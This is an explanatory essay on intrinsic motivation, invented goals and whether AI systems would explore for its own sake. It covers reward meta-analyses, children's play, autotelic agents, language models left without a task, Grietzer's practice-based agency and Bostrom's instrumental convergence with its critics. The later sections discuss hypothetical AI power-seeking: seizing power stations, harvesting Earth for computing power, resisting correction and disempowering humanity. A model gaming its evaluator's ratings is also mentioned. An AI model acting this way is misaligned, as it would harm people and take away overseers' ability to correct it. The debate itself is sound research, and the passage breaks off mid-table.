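The experiment was small, with about 17 children in each group, all from one university nursery school. Hundreds of later comparisons led to a long dispute over how general the effect is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and found little harm from rewards overall, except when people expected a tangible reward and got it simply for doing the task.

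Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan objected that this analysis had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and nobody can lose an interest they never had. Their own analysis, published in 1999, covered 128 studies. They measured the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people in standard deviations, so that −0.4 is a modest but noticeable drop. The time people freely chose to spend on the activity changed by:

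- −0.40 after rewards for taking part;
- −0.36 after rewards for completing the task;
- −0.28 after rewards for doing well;
- +0.33 after praise.

Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko responded in 2001 with an analysis of 145 studies, this time separating dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased people's motivation for dull tasks. For interesting tasks, tangible rewards again reduced motivation when people expected them and they depended little on performance. Cameron, Pierce and Banko denied that rewards for good performance generally did harm, and this is the main factual disagreement that remains. Both sides agree that the kind of reward Lepper and his colleagues used does harm motivation for interesting tasks. Structural Learning also describes the effect as depending on the type of reward, whether people expect it, and how interested they were at the start.

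Callard's student promises herself chocolate for staying awake. This is an expected, tangible reward, which is the worst kind for someone who already loves music. But symphonies still bore her, so the chocolate may do no harm until the class starts teaching her to enjoy them. The experiments mostly concern rewards from other people, so they may not apply to one she promises herself.

### Children who take the long way round

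The children in Lepper's study already had a pastime they liked, whereas Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, looked at goals that children make up on the spot. They suspected that children at play deliberately make tasks harder than they need to be, as golfers do when they agree to use a club instead of placing the ball in the hole by hand.

They first asked 24 children, mostly aged three to six, to watch pairs of characters doing the same task and say which one was playing. In one pair, for instance, one character picked up sticks from the ground, while the other used the less efficient method of jumping for sticks on a tree. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character all three times, and nine did so twice. This is weak evidence on its own, because the children had to pick one of the two and the inefficient actions were also more eye-catching.

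A second experiment gave 38 four- and five-year-olds a chance to be inefficient themselves. In one room, some pencils stood in a cup within easy reach and others hung on the wall, where some children had to jump for them. In another, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. An adult either asked for help getting the object or suggested that the child play a game to get it. Each child did one task as help and the other as a game. Thirty-one of the 38 children got the object the easy way when helping, while 25 chose a harder way when playing.

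Chu and Schulz describe the behaviour of the children who made things harder as "conditionally rational", meaning that it was efficient given the goal each child had set herself. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who didn't go directly to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child walked round it five times, and at one point put the stickers back so that she could go round again. Another went round backwards.

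In the last experiments, children searched for a ball or for a button that played music. The ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. A child who starts with the single drawer will open 4.25 drawers on average to find the ball, while one who starts with the twelve will open 9.75. Children looked for the music button on either a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Each child first searched one set of materials because they needed the ball or the music for another toy, and then played hide-and-seek with the other set.

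| Children | Chose the larger search when they needed the object | Chose the larger search when playing |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Aged 4–5, repeat of the experiment | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Aged 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

Most of the older children who picked the harder search in play could say which search was easier, so they had not simply misunderstood. The three-year-olds preferred the larger search in both cases and did no better than chance when asked which was easier. They may not have grasped the difference, or they may have treated everything as a game.

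These results count against a model in which children always reach the named target with as little effort as possible. Chu and Schulz go further and conclude that rewards for learning don't adequately explain such play either. The searching experiments are poor evidence for that. In hide-and-seek, a child with a single drawer to search already knows where the ball must be, but with twelve drawers she has something to find out, so an agent that rewarded itself for information gain would also choose the twelve. A child who just wanted the game to last would do the same. The spiral is better evidence, since a child can't learn much from a fifth lap of the carpet.

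The experiments are consistent with a model in which the child maximises a utility function over histories, and walking the spiral is part of what she wants. They also fit a two-level model in which she first picks a goal and then pursues it efficiently, but they don't show how she picks it. The adults had used the word "game" and supplied the spiral and the hanging pencils, so some children may have guessed what sort of thing to do. Chu and Schulz admit that children left to themselves might have stuck the stickers all over the room.

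Chu and Schulz speculate that people invent problems like these because an arbitrary problem forces them to make plans they would not otherwise have thought of. Someone who explores only where she expects to learn something will miss whatever she had no reason to expect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Play* also presents this explanation as speculation. On this view, an adult playing solitaire is rewarded for thinking, even if she learns nothing. Chu and Schulz predict, but did not test, that children would run faster for thirty meaningless "balloop points" than for a part that makes a toy work, and would rather tidy pencils into a box with a hole in the bottom.

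### Invented goals as programs

Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space in his supermarket's car park. In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues use him as an example of how much more varied people's goals are than those researchers usually give to machines. They wanted to know whether a computer could represent goals like his and invent new ones.

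In one study, researchers asked people online to explore a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks and furniture, and to invent a scored game for one player. People described their games in ordinary English and could then play and revise them. This produced 98 usable games. Most people threw balls and stacked blocks, while a few threw blocks and nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a short program. Every program has a part describing what the player should do and a part for the scoring. It may also have instructions for setting up the room and a rule for when the game ends. In one game, the player throws a ball at a wall and catches it, for a point each time. A program for it can go through a record of play in stages:

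1. Wait until the player is holding a ball.
2. Check that the ball leaves her hand and touches a wall while it is moving.
3. When she holds or touches the ball again, add one point and return to the start.

This reward depends on the past, since holding a ball earns a point only if the player has just bounced it off a wall. But the program needs to store only the current stage, not the full history. If the player could see that stage as well as the room, the reward would be Markov. Many invented goals may therefore be easier to express as rewards than the painter's wish never to repeat herself.

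The programs also show how people build new games from old parts. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different building blocks when they ignored which objects were involved. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, and 63 appeared only once.

To generate new games, they first needed a measure of how much a program resembles a human game. They described each program g by 89 features, φ(g), such as its length, whether any part is redundant, and whether people had managed to do similar things in the room. The score is a weighted sum of these features:

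f(g) = θ · φ(g)

They learned the weights, θ, from comparisons between real games and damaged copies. For each of the 98 games, they made 1,024 copies by deleting part of the program and filling the gap at random. The weights had to make this share as large as possible:

exp f(real) / (exp f(real) + Σ exp f(damaged))

If a real game scores 3 and two damaged copies score 1 and 0, the share is about 0.84. Raising the real game's score to 4 would increase the share to 0.94.

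They then used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each niche. The niches depended on features such as how many kinds of throwing and stacking a game involved. The search started from random programs, then changed or recombined them. It filled 2,000 niches, of which the human games occupied only 47. Half of the new games scored higher than the median human game.

A hundred other people rated human and generated games without knowing which was which. They gave 892 sets of ratings for qualities such as fun, creativity and how human each game seemed. Generated games from niches that also contained a human game did not differ significantly from the human ones on any of the seven questions. Raters found games from the other niches harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like. Raters often disagreed with each other, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. The more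 successful generated games also came only from the roughly 2 per cent of niches where people had already invented a game.

In one generated game from an empty niche, the player throws golf balls into a bin and then loses four points for each ball that stays there. A computer can score this game, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to play it. Games with higher learned scores struck people as more fun and easier to understand, but also as less creative. Davidson and colleagues think the learned score favours the most typical games. It would be a poor guide for a painter who wants to do something new.

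The study shows that a program can score each of a wide range of invented goals. This is less surprising given that the instructions required a scoring system and the researchers left out games that were too vague or subjective. They point out that any goal can be scored by giving a point for achieving it. But they are unsure how to write a program for "I want to do well in school", and writing one for "make this picture better" would be at least as hard.

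The model does not show why a person chose one goal rather than another. A program could tick off Wild's parking spaces and show when he had finished, but it wouldn't explain why he chose that goal instead of, say, climbing every hill in the county. Davidson and colleagues say that their model leaves out any higher-level objective that might guide the choice, and they suggest curiosity, novelty or learning progress as candidates for future work. The study therefore supplies only the lower level of the standard repair.

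### Machines that choose their own goals

Researchers call artificial agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they set their own goals and learn to reach them. Such an agent needs a way to represent possible goals, a function that scores its success at each one, and a rule for choosing what to try next. It picks a goal, attempts it, scores the attempt and learns from the result before picking another. The CURIOUS system, for example, chose what to practise based on how fast its success rate was changing.

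Researchers usually give agents their own goals for practical reasons. Chu and Schulz note that such agents can keep learning where outside rewards are rare. Davidson and colleagues add that these goals are often poor by human standards. Many are just positions for the agent or an object to reach, or short descriptions in words.

Language models have widened the range of goals a system can set itself. In Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the building game Minecraft, the language model GPT-4 suggests each new task based on what the player has and where it is. It then writes code to carry out the task and saves working code for later use. The tasks can vary widely, and nobody lists them in advance, but the researchers gave the model a standing instruction to discover as many different things as possible.

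Autotelic agents are working examples of the standard repair. Their goals change, but the rule for selecting them usually stays as the designer wrote it. A fixed rule can therefore produce a long and varied series of goals. This counts against the view that changing aims rule out optimisation, but it doesn't show that human aims form in the same way. A CURIOUS robot would be more like Callard's student if it stopped pursuing improvement and came to value something its rule doesn't mention.

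### Language models without a task

A designer could also leave out the rule and see what a language model does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this with six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Szeider told each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Whenever the model finished a response, the system started it again with its earlier messages and a set of notes it could add to. The model could also write to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

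The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the model gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. Which of these happened depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six of their runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs. Only xAI's Grok 4 did all three, once each.

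One o3 run looks a little like Simon's painter at work. It began with the behaviour of ants, moved on to algorithms based on ants' scent trails, and then proposed a trail that repels. It worked out equations for this, identified a use in keeping machines away from dangerous actions, and wrote a program to test that use. It could not run the program, so it spent the last cycle checking the code by hand and found four bugs. In another run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and then changed its experiment to predict only the type of action.

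The prompt effectively gave the models in these runs a task. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said it must choose what to explore. In the run on ants, o3 adopted the objective of building up knowledge "through continuous exploration", which repeats the prompt almost word for word. No model could choose to do nothing, because the system kept restarting it. The operator's answers also influenced some runs. An Opus run changed direction after the operator remarked that he was mortal.

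The agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Szeider ran each model only three times and used settings that make its choice of words nearly the same each time. He attributes the patterns to the models' training text and does not claim that the models are conscious. The results count against the expectation that a model with no set task would act at random, at least for these models and this prompt. They are compatible with a model that prefers some activities to others, and with one that merely continues in the style its training made most likely.

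Choices could help to separate these, as they do for the painter. An experimenter could offer the o3 agent a finished, working version of its ant program partway through a run, or let it give something up to carry on with the project. Szeider only observed the models, so his study can't show whether any of them would have turned the offer down.

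## The view that practices, rather than goals, guide such activity

The painter who turned a harbour into a sunset could see promise in the orange smear partly because she had spent years looking at other people's pictures. Alasdair MacIntyre thought that activities like painting get their point from standards that people share. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from his book *After Virtue*, he defines a practice as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. These standards partly define the activity, and people who try to meet them gain goods internal to it. In the process, they extend both their ability to excel and their idea of what is worth aiming at. MacIntyre counts chess, farming, physics and painting as practices, but not noughts and crosses, planting turnips or laying bricks.

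To explain internal goods, MacIntyre imagines paying a seven-year-old in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Later she may want what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and then cheating would defeat her purpose. The sweets are an external good, like money or fame, because she could get them in other ways. The skill is an internal good because she can get it only from chess or a very similar game. Many practices offer both kinds of good. Keith Breen, whom *On MacIntyre* quotes, gives fishing and farming as examples. A fisherman can want a good catch and also want to keep fishing.

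The standards of a practice change over time. Medieval painters made icons of saints, and nobody asked whether the face resembled the real St Peter's. In the fifteenth century, some Flemish and German painters began to show the heavy eyelids and lined mouths of particular people. Rembrandt later combined the two approaches in naturalistic portraits that were also a new kind of icon. MacIntyre concludes that neither painting nor physics has a goal "fixed for all time".

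This view helps to explain where new aims come from, which a fixed rule for choosing between aims doesn't explain. It also gives Callard's music student a reason to trust her teacher. MacIntyre says that a listener must accept that she can't yet judge music if she is ever to learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. But some open-ended intrinsic goals don't belong to any practice. A man can love strolling for its own sake without having a standard of excellent strolling or wanting to stroll better than people did in the past.

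### "Promote x x-ingly"

In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer builds on MacIntyre to argue that rational people don't have goals, and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. By a goal he means an outcome that an agent values separately from what she does to bring it about. He calls agents with such goals consequentialists. As a rough test, a consequentialist values two courses of events almost equally if they differ only in whether she performs a certain action. The man painting his fence counts as a consequentialist, since he would be about as happy if the same coat of paint had got there without him, but the painter who refuses the machine-made canvas does not.

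On this view, the painter still has a goal in the ordinary sense of something she values and pursues. Grietzer also accepts that anyone can rewrite a policy as a utility function, and that the agents he describes may maximise expected utility, although he thinks the function would look unnatural.

Grietzer asks what reasoning contributes to a good life. He answers that a mathematician, for example, is trying to take part excellently in an open-ended process that she values. He rejects two other answers. If her reasoning were valuable only in itself, her work would be a kind of ritual, but she is trying to advance mathematics. If it were valuable only for its results, it would be hard to find the good that the results were for, because mathematics largely consists of things like proofs, just as friendship largely consists of things like heart-to-heart talks. He sums up his view as "promote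 x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and someone who cares about honesty promotes honesty honestly.

### What makes mathematics good

Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, whose *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists 21 qualities that good mathematics can have, including rigour, beauty, clear explanation and usefulness. Tao sees no obvious way to combine them into a single ranking. What a field needs also depends on its state, since a young field may benefit from bold conjectures and a mature one from systematic theory. A field that pursues only one or two of the qualities can stagnate, for example by producing ever more elegant proofs of classical results without discovering anything new.

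But Tao also finds that good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of other kinds. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured in 1936 that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, even one in a thousand, must contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975, and his intricate proof produced a tool that turned out to have many uses in the study of networks. Hillel Furstenberg found a second proof by treating the problem as one about systems that change over time, and Timothy Gowers found another using Fourier analysis. Ben Green and Tao drew on several of these approaches to prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as the five-term sequence 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. They also used a construction from a paper retracted because of an unrelated error.

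Tao concludes that the best mathematics is part of a "greater mathematical story", and that mathematicians often sense that a piece of work is "on to something" without being able to define what they sense.

Grietzer generalises this by defining a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for scoring actions, and resources, in which high-scoring actions tend to cause more high-scoring actions. He also thinks "mathematical excellence" would not refer to anything unless the most excellent mathematical actions were also roughly the best at increasing the total of excellent mathematics in future. This stronger condition applies only in ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire promised mathematics 100 billion dollars on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division might do more for the subject than any theorem, but it wouldn't be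 excellent.

Tao's story supports the definition better than it supports the stronger condition. It shows excellent work leading to more excellent work. But Tao chose a famous success, and he admits that without hindsight it is hard to predict which work will have this effect. The story also cannot show that mathematicians would have achieved less by spending those years on something else.

### Values that support each other

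Grietzer thinks that if freedom promotes other good things and also tends to sustain itself, this is evidence that it is worth valuing in its own right. He compares it to health. A healthy tiger tends to be healthy five minutes later, because its body maintains itself, and this is part of what "healthy" means. If freedom reliably makes people healthier, more comfortable and longer-lived, someone who sorts her values into ends and means may instead decide that it is only a means to those benefits, and that she has been counting them twice.

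On this view, a person reflecting on her values looks for a network of values that strengthen each other, rather than trying to reduce them to a short list of ultimate ends. Grietzer thinks people really argue this way. For example, someone defending quantum physics will mention the technology it made possible without meaning that physics is valuable only for its technology. If she had to separate means from ends, she could either leave out the technology and sound dogmatic, or mention it and seem to concede that physics is just a tool.

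But she could instead say that physics is valuable both in itself and for its effects. A utility function over histories can include both, as Clara's included landfalls and reaching port. Grietzer himself says that consequentialist writers explain values away out of habit, not because their theory requires it.

Mutual support is also weak evidence of value, because bad things support each other too. In a blood feud, each killing leads to another, and the families may have exact standards for a proper revenge. Grietzer can exclude the feud, since he requires that a practice's excellence go with smaller things that already seem valuable, such as elegant proofs. But then the case for a practice's value depends largely on the judgement that those smaller things are valuable.

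### Maximising under a constraint

Grietzer writes that his agents "seek to optimize aggregate action-scores specifically via high-scoring action". We can write this as an ordinary optimisation problem. Let q(a) be the score of an action a, and let c be the lowest score the agent will accept. She chooses actions a₁, a₂, … to

maximise the expected value of Σ q(aₜ), with q(aₜ) ≥ c for every t

Suppose a mathematician is planning the next three years and won't do anything that scores less than 5.

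| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write good papers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Fake a result to win a large grant | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Write a textbook, then better papers | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |

The constraint makes her write the textbook when she would otherwise fake the result. It works like the rules of golf, within which a player still minimises his strokes. Such an agent is therefore still optimising, though not for an outcome that she values separately from her actions.

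For qualities such as kindness and honesty, Grietzer proposes a softer rule, in which the value of an action is

V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(X(a))

For honesty, x(a) is how honest the action is and X(a) is the total honesty the agent expects of her later actions. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g can never reach 3. A blunt answer scores 9 for its own honesty and 1.5 for expected later honesty, a total of 10.5. A tactful answer that leaves out a detail scores only 8.5 for its own honesty, but people will keep asking her for advice, so it scores 2.25 for later honesty and has the higher total, 10.75. A lie scores 2 for its own honesty, so its total stays below 5 however much honesty it would lead to later.

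This agent maximises something whenever she acts, but not always the same thing. Suppose a lie tomorrow would make her far more honest in later years. Today she would prefer the future in which she tells it, because the lie is only one low score in a large future total. Tomorrow the lie will be her present action, and she will refuse to tell it. She has learned nothing overnight, so no fixed utility function over histories can account for both preferences. This reversal is a better reason to distinguish her from an ordinary maximiser than the claim that she has no goals.

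Both formulas also assume a fixed standard, but the history of portraits suggests that standards change. If the mathematician scores future work by today's standard, she may undervalue the next great change in her subject. If she scores it by the standard people will hold then, she could raise the total by persuading everyone that bad mathematics is good. Pettigrew faced the same choice between a person's present and future utilities.

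Grietzer answers that people committed to a practice try to influence its future, including its standards, mainly by doing excellent work. He compares the process to natural selection, in which nobody has to know the result in advance. He also holds that a practice's ultimate standards are partly defined as whatever this process leads to. We could add a rule to the formula that only high-scoring actions may change the standard. That would exclude the mathematician's trick, but it wouldn't guarantee improvement, and MacIntyre points out that practices can decline.

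Adding up excellence makes sense only within a practice. Grietzer asks whether someone who thinks Aristotle's philosophy is the best should fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce classical Greek thought. Adding up the excellence of each civilisation seems to favour this unless copies count for less, and he thinks any rule for discounting them would be arbitrary. A working philosopher doesn't need such a rule, because she only has to compare ways of continuing the philosophy she takes part in.

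### Doing what someone like me would do

Few mathematicians probably calculate either formula as they work. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, suggest that people usually decide by working out what sort of situation they are in and who they are, then doing what someone like them would do there. They think the brain does this by completing patterns it has learned from its culture, much as a language model continues a text. In their view, listing options and choosing the one with the highest expected value is another learned pattern, which communities such as economists teach and enforce.

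A master craftsman may therefore look like an optimiser without being one. Leibo and colleagues cite research on Hadza bow makers, whose bows provide most of their people's meat. The experts didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". The painter who reaches for the ochre likewise doesn't compare possible strokes.

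This account fits invention less well. Someone who asked only what painters of seascapes do would not have painted like J. M. W. Turner, whom MacIntyre credits with transforming the seascape. A painter's role can include being original, but that doesn't tell her which original picture to paint. The two accounts also differ over what gives a standard its authority. For Leibo and colleagues, a norm depends on other people's approval and disapproval, and its content is largely arbitrary. MacIntyre thinks judgements about painting can be right or wrong.

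An earlier and longer paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), claims that pattern completion can match every prediction of a reward-based theory if the network is powerful enough. But a network that can complete any pattern can fit any behaviour, as can an unrestricted utility function. Leibo and colleagues prefer their theory because they consider it simpler, with one mechanism and no separate utility function. But that mechanism has to learn an entire culture before it can predict anything, so it isn't obvious that their theory assumes less.

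### Whether mathematics has safe boundaries

Grietzer thinks AI systems would be safer if they valued practices in this way. He compares scientists who spread their beliefs by publishing research with scientists who also use propaganda, bribery and threats. Both groups may want the truth to win, but science can correct the first group's mistakes because that group's influence depends on how good its work is.

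An AI system whose goal was to produce as much good mathematics as possible might take over the planet to get more computing power, which would help with almost any goal. Grietzer argues that mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude this. A system that kept within them would try to influence the future only by contributing excellent mathematical work. He calls the prospects good but not simple, because it is unclear which steps count as part of doing mathematics. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. The steps an AI mathematician might take range from opening a programming tool or searching for new papers to harvesting the Earth for computing power.

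The constrained formula has the same difficulty. If the constraint requires every action to be excellent mathematics, the system can't buy electricity. If the constraint applies only to mathematical actions, the system can buy electricity, but it can also seize a power station, and both would raise the total.

Grietzer's solution is to pair each practice with support practices, such as raising money, coaching and building offices, which have their own standards. A good couples' therapist, for instance, helps a relationship without being part of it. MacIntyre had similarly argued that practices can't last without institutions such as laboratories and chess clubs, which deal in money and power and so tend to corrupt the practices they support.

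A support practice may still be dangerous to everyone else. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that treats a couple there impeccably but harvests the Earth for computing power to treat them even better. He concludes that every practice also needs general virtues, such as kindness and honesty, which he regards as practices that apply everywhere. He intends his softer rule for these virtues, and would also apply it to an AI system's willingness to accept correction. A system that maximised its acceptance of correction over its lifetime might seize power to prevent anyone from making it less correctable. A system that followed the softer rule would refuse, because seizing power is itself a way of resisting correction.

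By this point, most of the safety comes from the general virtues rather than from mathematics. That seems right, since excellent work can do harm without anyone seizing anything. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses Tao's list to teach students that mathematicians' ideas of good and beautiful mathematics are often disconnected from ethics. MacIntyre also allowed that a great violinist can be vicious, though he thought such people rely on the virtues of others to sustain the practice.

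A commenter on The Gradient's newsletter objected that Grietzer never asks what the nature of a machine is. If a machine's nature is to optimise, his formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which excludes nothing. If machines have some other kind of excellence, he needs to explain why it would resemble human virtue. The commenter added that training machines in human virtues imposes outside standards on them, which Grietzer says people shouldn't do to a practice.

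The complaint about outside standards is the weaker one, because everyone who takes up a practice begins by accepting standards that other people developed. A new AI system also has no practice of its own for those standards to override. The question about the nature of machines is harder, because Grietzer allows that ordinary optimisers may also be a natural kind of agent. He therefore needs a reason to expect training to produce the kind he describes instead.

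Grietzer's reason is that a successful honest action makes further honest action more likely, both in the agent and in the people around it. Training can use this tendency only if honest action is effective enough. He gives the example of an ambitious actor who could become President of the United States and then have great directors offer her parts, or could start in a regional theatre, where each good performance brings better directors and parts. Training would favour the theatre only if good performances created enough opportunities to make up for the power she gave up.

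It would also need a reliable score. Grietzer suggests that a language model could rate each action, and that experts could check whether each round of training produced a better judge. But a system might learn to get high ratings without acting well. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) reports a similar warning from Tao, who said in a lecture that year that the use of AI in mathematics is particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. If systems produce correct proofs in huge numbers, for example, a proof may become a much weaker sign that someone has found a promising idea.

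The argument about training is still largely untested. In his Manifund funding proposal, *virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, Grietzer planned to spend three to four months working out his claims, starting to find empirical support for them, and turning them into language-model training guidelines that others could test.

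## Whether advanced AI would hold such goals, and whether they would lead it to seek power

Grietzer wants AI systems to value activities such as mathematics for their own sake. Some people expect this to happen without special effort, because they think a very intelligent machine would have to explore and learn, and so would come to love doing both. Yudkowsky accepts that such a machine would explore, but thinks it could do so purely as a means to other goals.

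### Exploring without enjoying it

In the essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky puts boredom alongside sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities that matter most to the value of the future. He uses "boredom" to mean wanting a steady supply of new things. People don't mind repeating very small actions, such as breathing, or very general ones, such as thinking, but they want the activities in between to keep changing. Playing one level of a video game for ever would be dull even if the colours changed slightly each time.

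Yudkowsky thinks evolution gave people a taste for novelty because it made them explore, and that they now want novelty for its own sake. He warns against concluding that any rational agent would get bored. In his example, a machine that wanted only paperclips would first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to make them. As improvements became harder to find, it would think less and manufacture more, always by the best method it knew. One reader of the essay objected that plenty of people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year. If so, even human intelligence doesn't guarantee a love of novelty, which supports Yudkowsky's warning.

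He and Nate Soares develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose a curious person notices an odd patch of earth, digs there for no particular reason and finds treasure. Even if a machine had no way to estimate the benefit of that dig, they argue, it could notice how often such digging has been worthwhile in the past. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and of investigating odd patches of earth when digging takes little effort. This extends the lever calculation to benefits that the machine can't list in advance.

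Such a machine would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a driver who could take a drug that delighted her whenever she opened a car door. She already opens the door when she needs to get in, and the drug might keep her opening doors instead of driving. Promising the machine happiness wouldn't help either. If it wanted only titanium cubes, it could correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it would judge the change by its current goal, and it would predict that changing would lead to fewer cubes.

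Their example of exploration without curiosity is a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, with tastier cakes counting for more. It can't work out the best recipe without trying some. If it had a billion galaxies, it might use one of them over a million years to try every plausible kind of cheesecake once. Once it expected almost no improvement from further tasting, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cake and eat those until the end of time.

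Using one galaxy for this search would be worthwhile even if the test cakes counted for nothing, as long as the search made all the later cakes better by just over one part in a billion. The search stops when the remaining tasting is worth less than other uses of the same resources.

During the first million years, the cheesecake eater might look like an explorer. An experimenter could tell them apart by offering each a complete book of recipes with accurate ratings. The cheesecake eater would take the book and skip to the last stage, but an explorer who loved trying new cakes would have reason to refuse it.

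### How exploration could become a final goal

The best evidence that a means can turn into an end comes from evolution, and Yudkowsky himself relies on it. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproduction, yet it produced people who enjoy activities such as crosswords for their own sake. Training also selects a system for its results, so it might leave the system with a liking for whatever helped it get them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI system rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop drives, and that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final values. They still expect any such drive to differ from human curiosity, because there are many ways to make a complex mind investigate surprises.

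They think a superintelligence would most likely rely on pure calculation, which is more efficient and would never distract it with useless puzzles. They also suggest that an AI system with a basic curiosity drive might replace that drive with calculation. That would make sense if the system regarded its curiosity as a tool. But if it valued discovery for its own sake, it would lose something it wanted by making the change, and it would refuse for the same reason that the cube maker refuses happiness. They accept this in a footnote, which excludes AI systems that prefer to investigate in an emotional way.

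There is little direct evidence on either side. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players although nobody built pleasure or pain into it. This shows that a machine can plan well without feelings, but Stockfish is given the rules of chess and doesn't have to discover them. A proof by Lidayan and colleagues is more relevant because it identifies reward bonuses that encourage learning without changing what an ideal agent would do. Designers can therefore get a system to explore without making exploration a final goal, although the proof doesn't show that they usually will.

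Experiments on language models don't settle the question either. The mathematics scores of Dai and colleagues' model don't show whether it still liked surprise after its bonus ended, and Szeider told his models to explore. A more informative experiment would reward one group of models for exploring, give another group the same skills by other means, and then offer both a choice between exploring and being told the answer. The argument that curiosity isn't inevitable is strong, but without such results, the claim that advanced AI probably won't have it rests mainly on a judgement about efficiency.

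### From useful to pursued

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence suggests that an advanced AI system that valued exploration for its own sake, whether by accident or design, might be dangerous. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi could often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anyone who might interfere.

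Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to inferring that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take time that Gallow would rather spend differently, and would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligence could get rich with only minor drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

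Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that an agent could pursue power without pursuing enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Like most people, Thorstad wants money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To support Bostrom's conclusion, someone has to show that many AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

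In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that if "promoting" a goal is naturally understood as making success more likely, we have to specify the alternative it is more likely than. He imagines a man called Brett who, whatever he wants, has more reason to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison. This is worrying only if Brett is likely to face that choice.

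Acquiring an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but few agents will ever face that choice. The concern about AI seeking power depends on an extreme amount being better than a moderate amount, which is false for many goals. Someone with a dollar is as likely to get a stick of gum from the corner shop as someone with a million, and a person who wants to be middle-class has a reason to avoid the million.

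Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. A machine whose goal is to count grains of sand gets closer to that goal with every grain it counts, but building a power station doesn't in itself add to the count. A machine that plans ahead would still build the station if it expected to count more grains as a result, whether or not we say that building it promotes the goal. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with the one about probability, which brings back the question of alternatives.

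Gum and a middle-class life are easy or modest goals, and Sharadin admits that it seems more natural to want unlimited resources for an open-ended goal, such as calculating pi. His first reply is that Bostrom's thesis is about almost all goals, so Bostrom would have to show that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended. That is a fair criticism of the thesis, but it gives no reason to think that a machine we already know loves exploring wouldn't want unlimited resources. His second reply is that having great resources differs from trying to get them. Sharadin would be happy to own millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, and an attempt to acquire a vast amount can fail in worse ways than an attempt to acquire a little.

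### An explorer and a painter

Whether this second reply works depends on the details of the goal. Imagine a machine that runs a survey ship and values every newly mapped bay at 1, with no limit on how many it wants. It has more than enough coast to explore. It maps four bays a year, but it could instead stop for three years to build a second ship and then map eight a year.

| Years the machine cares about | Bays mapped with one ship | Bays mapped if it builds a second ship first |
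|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 16 |
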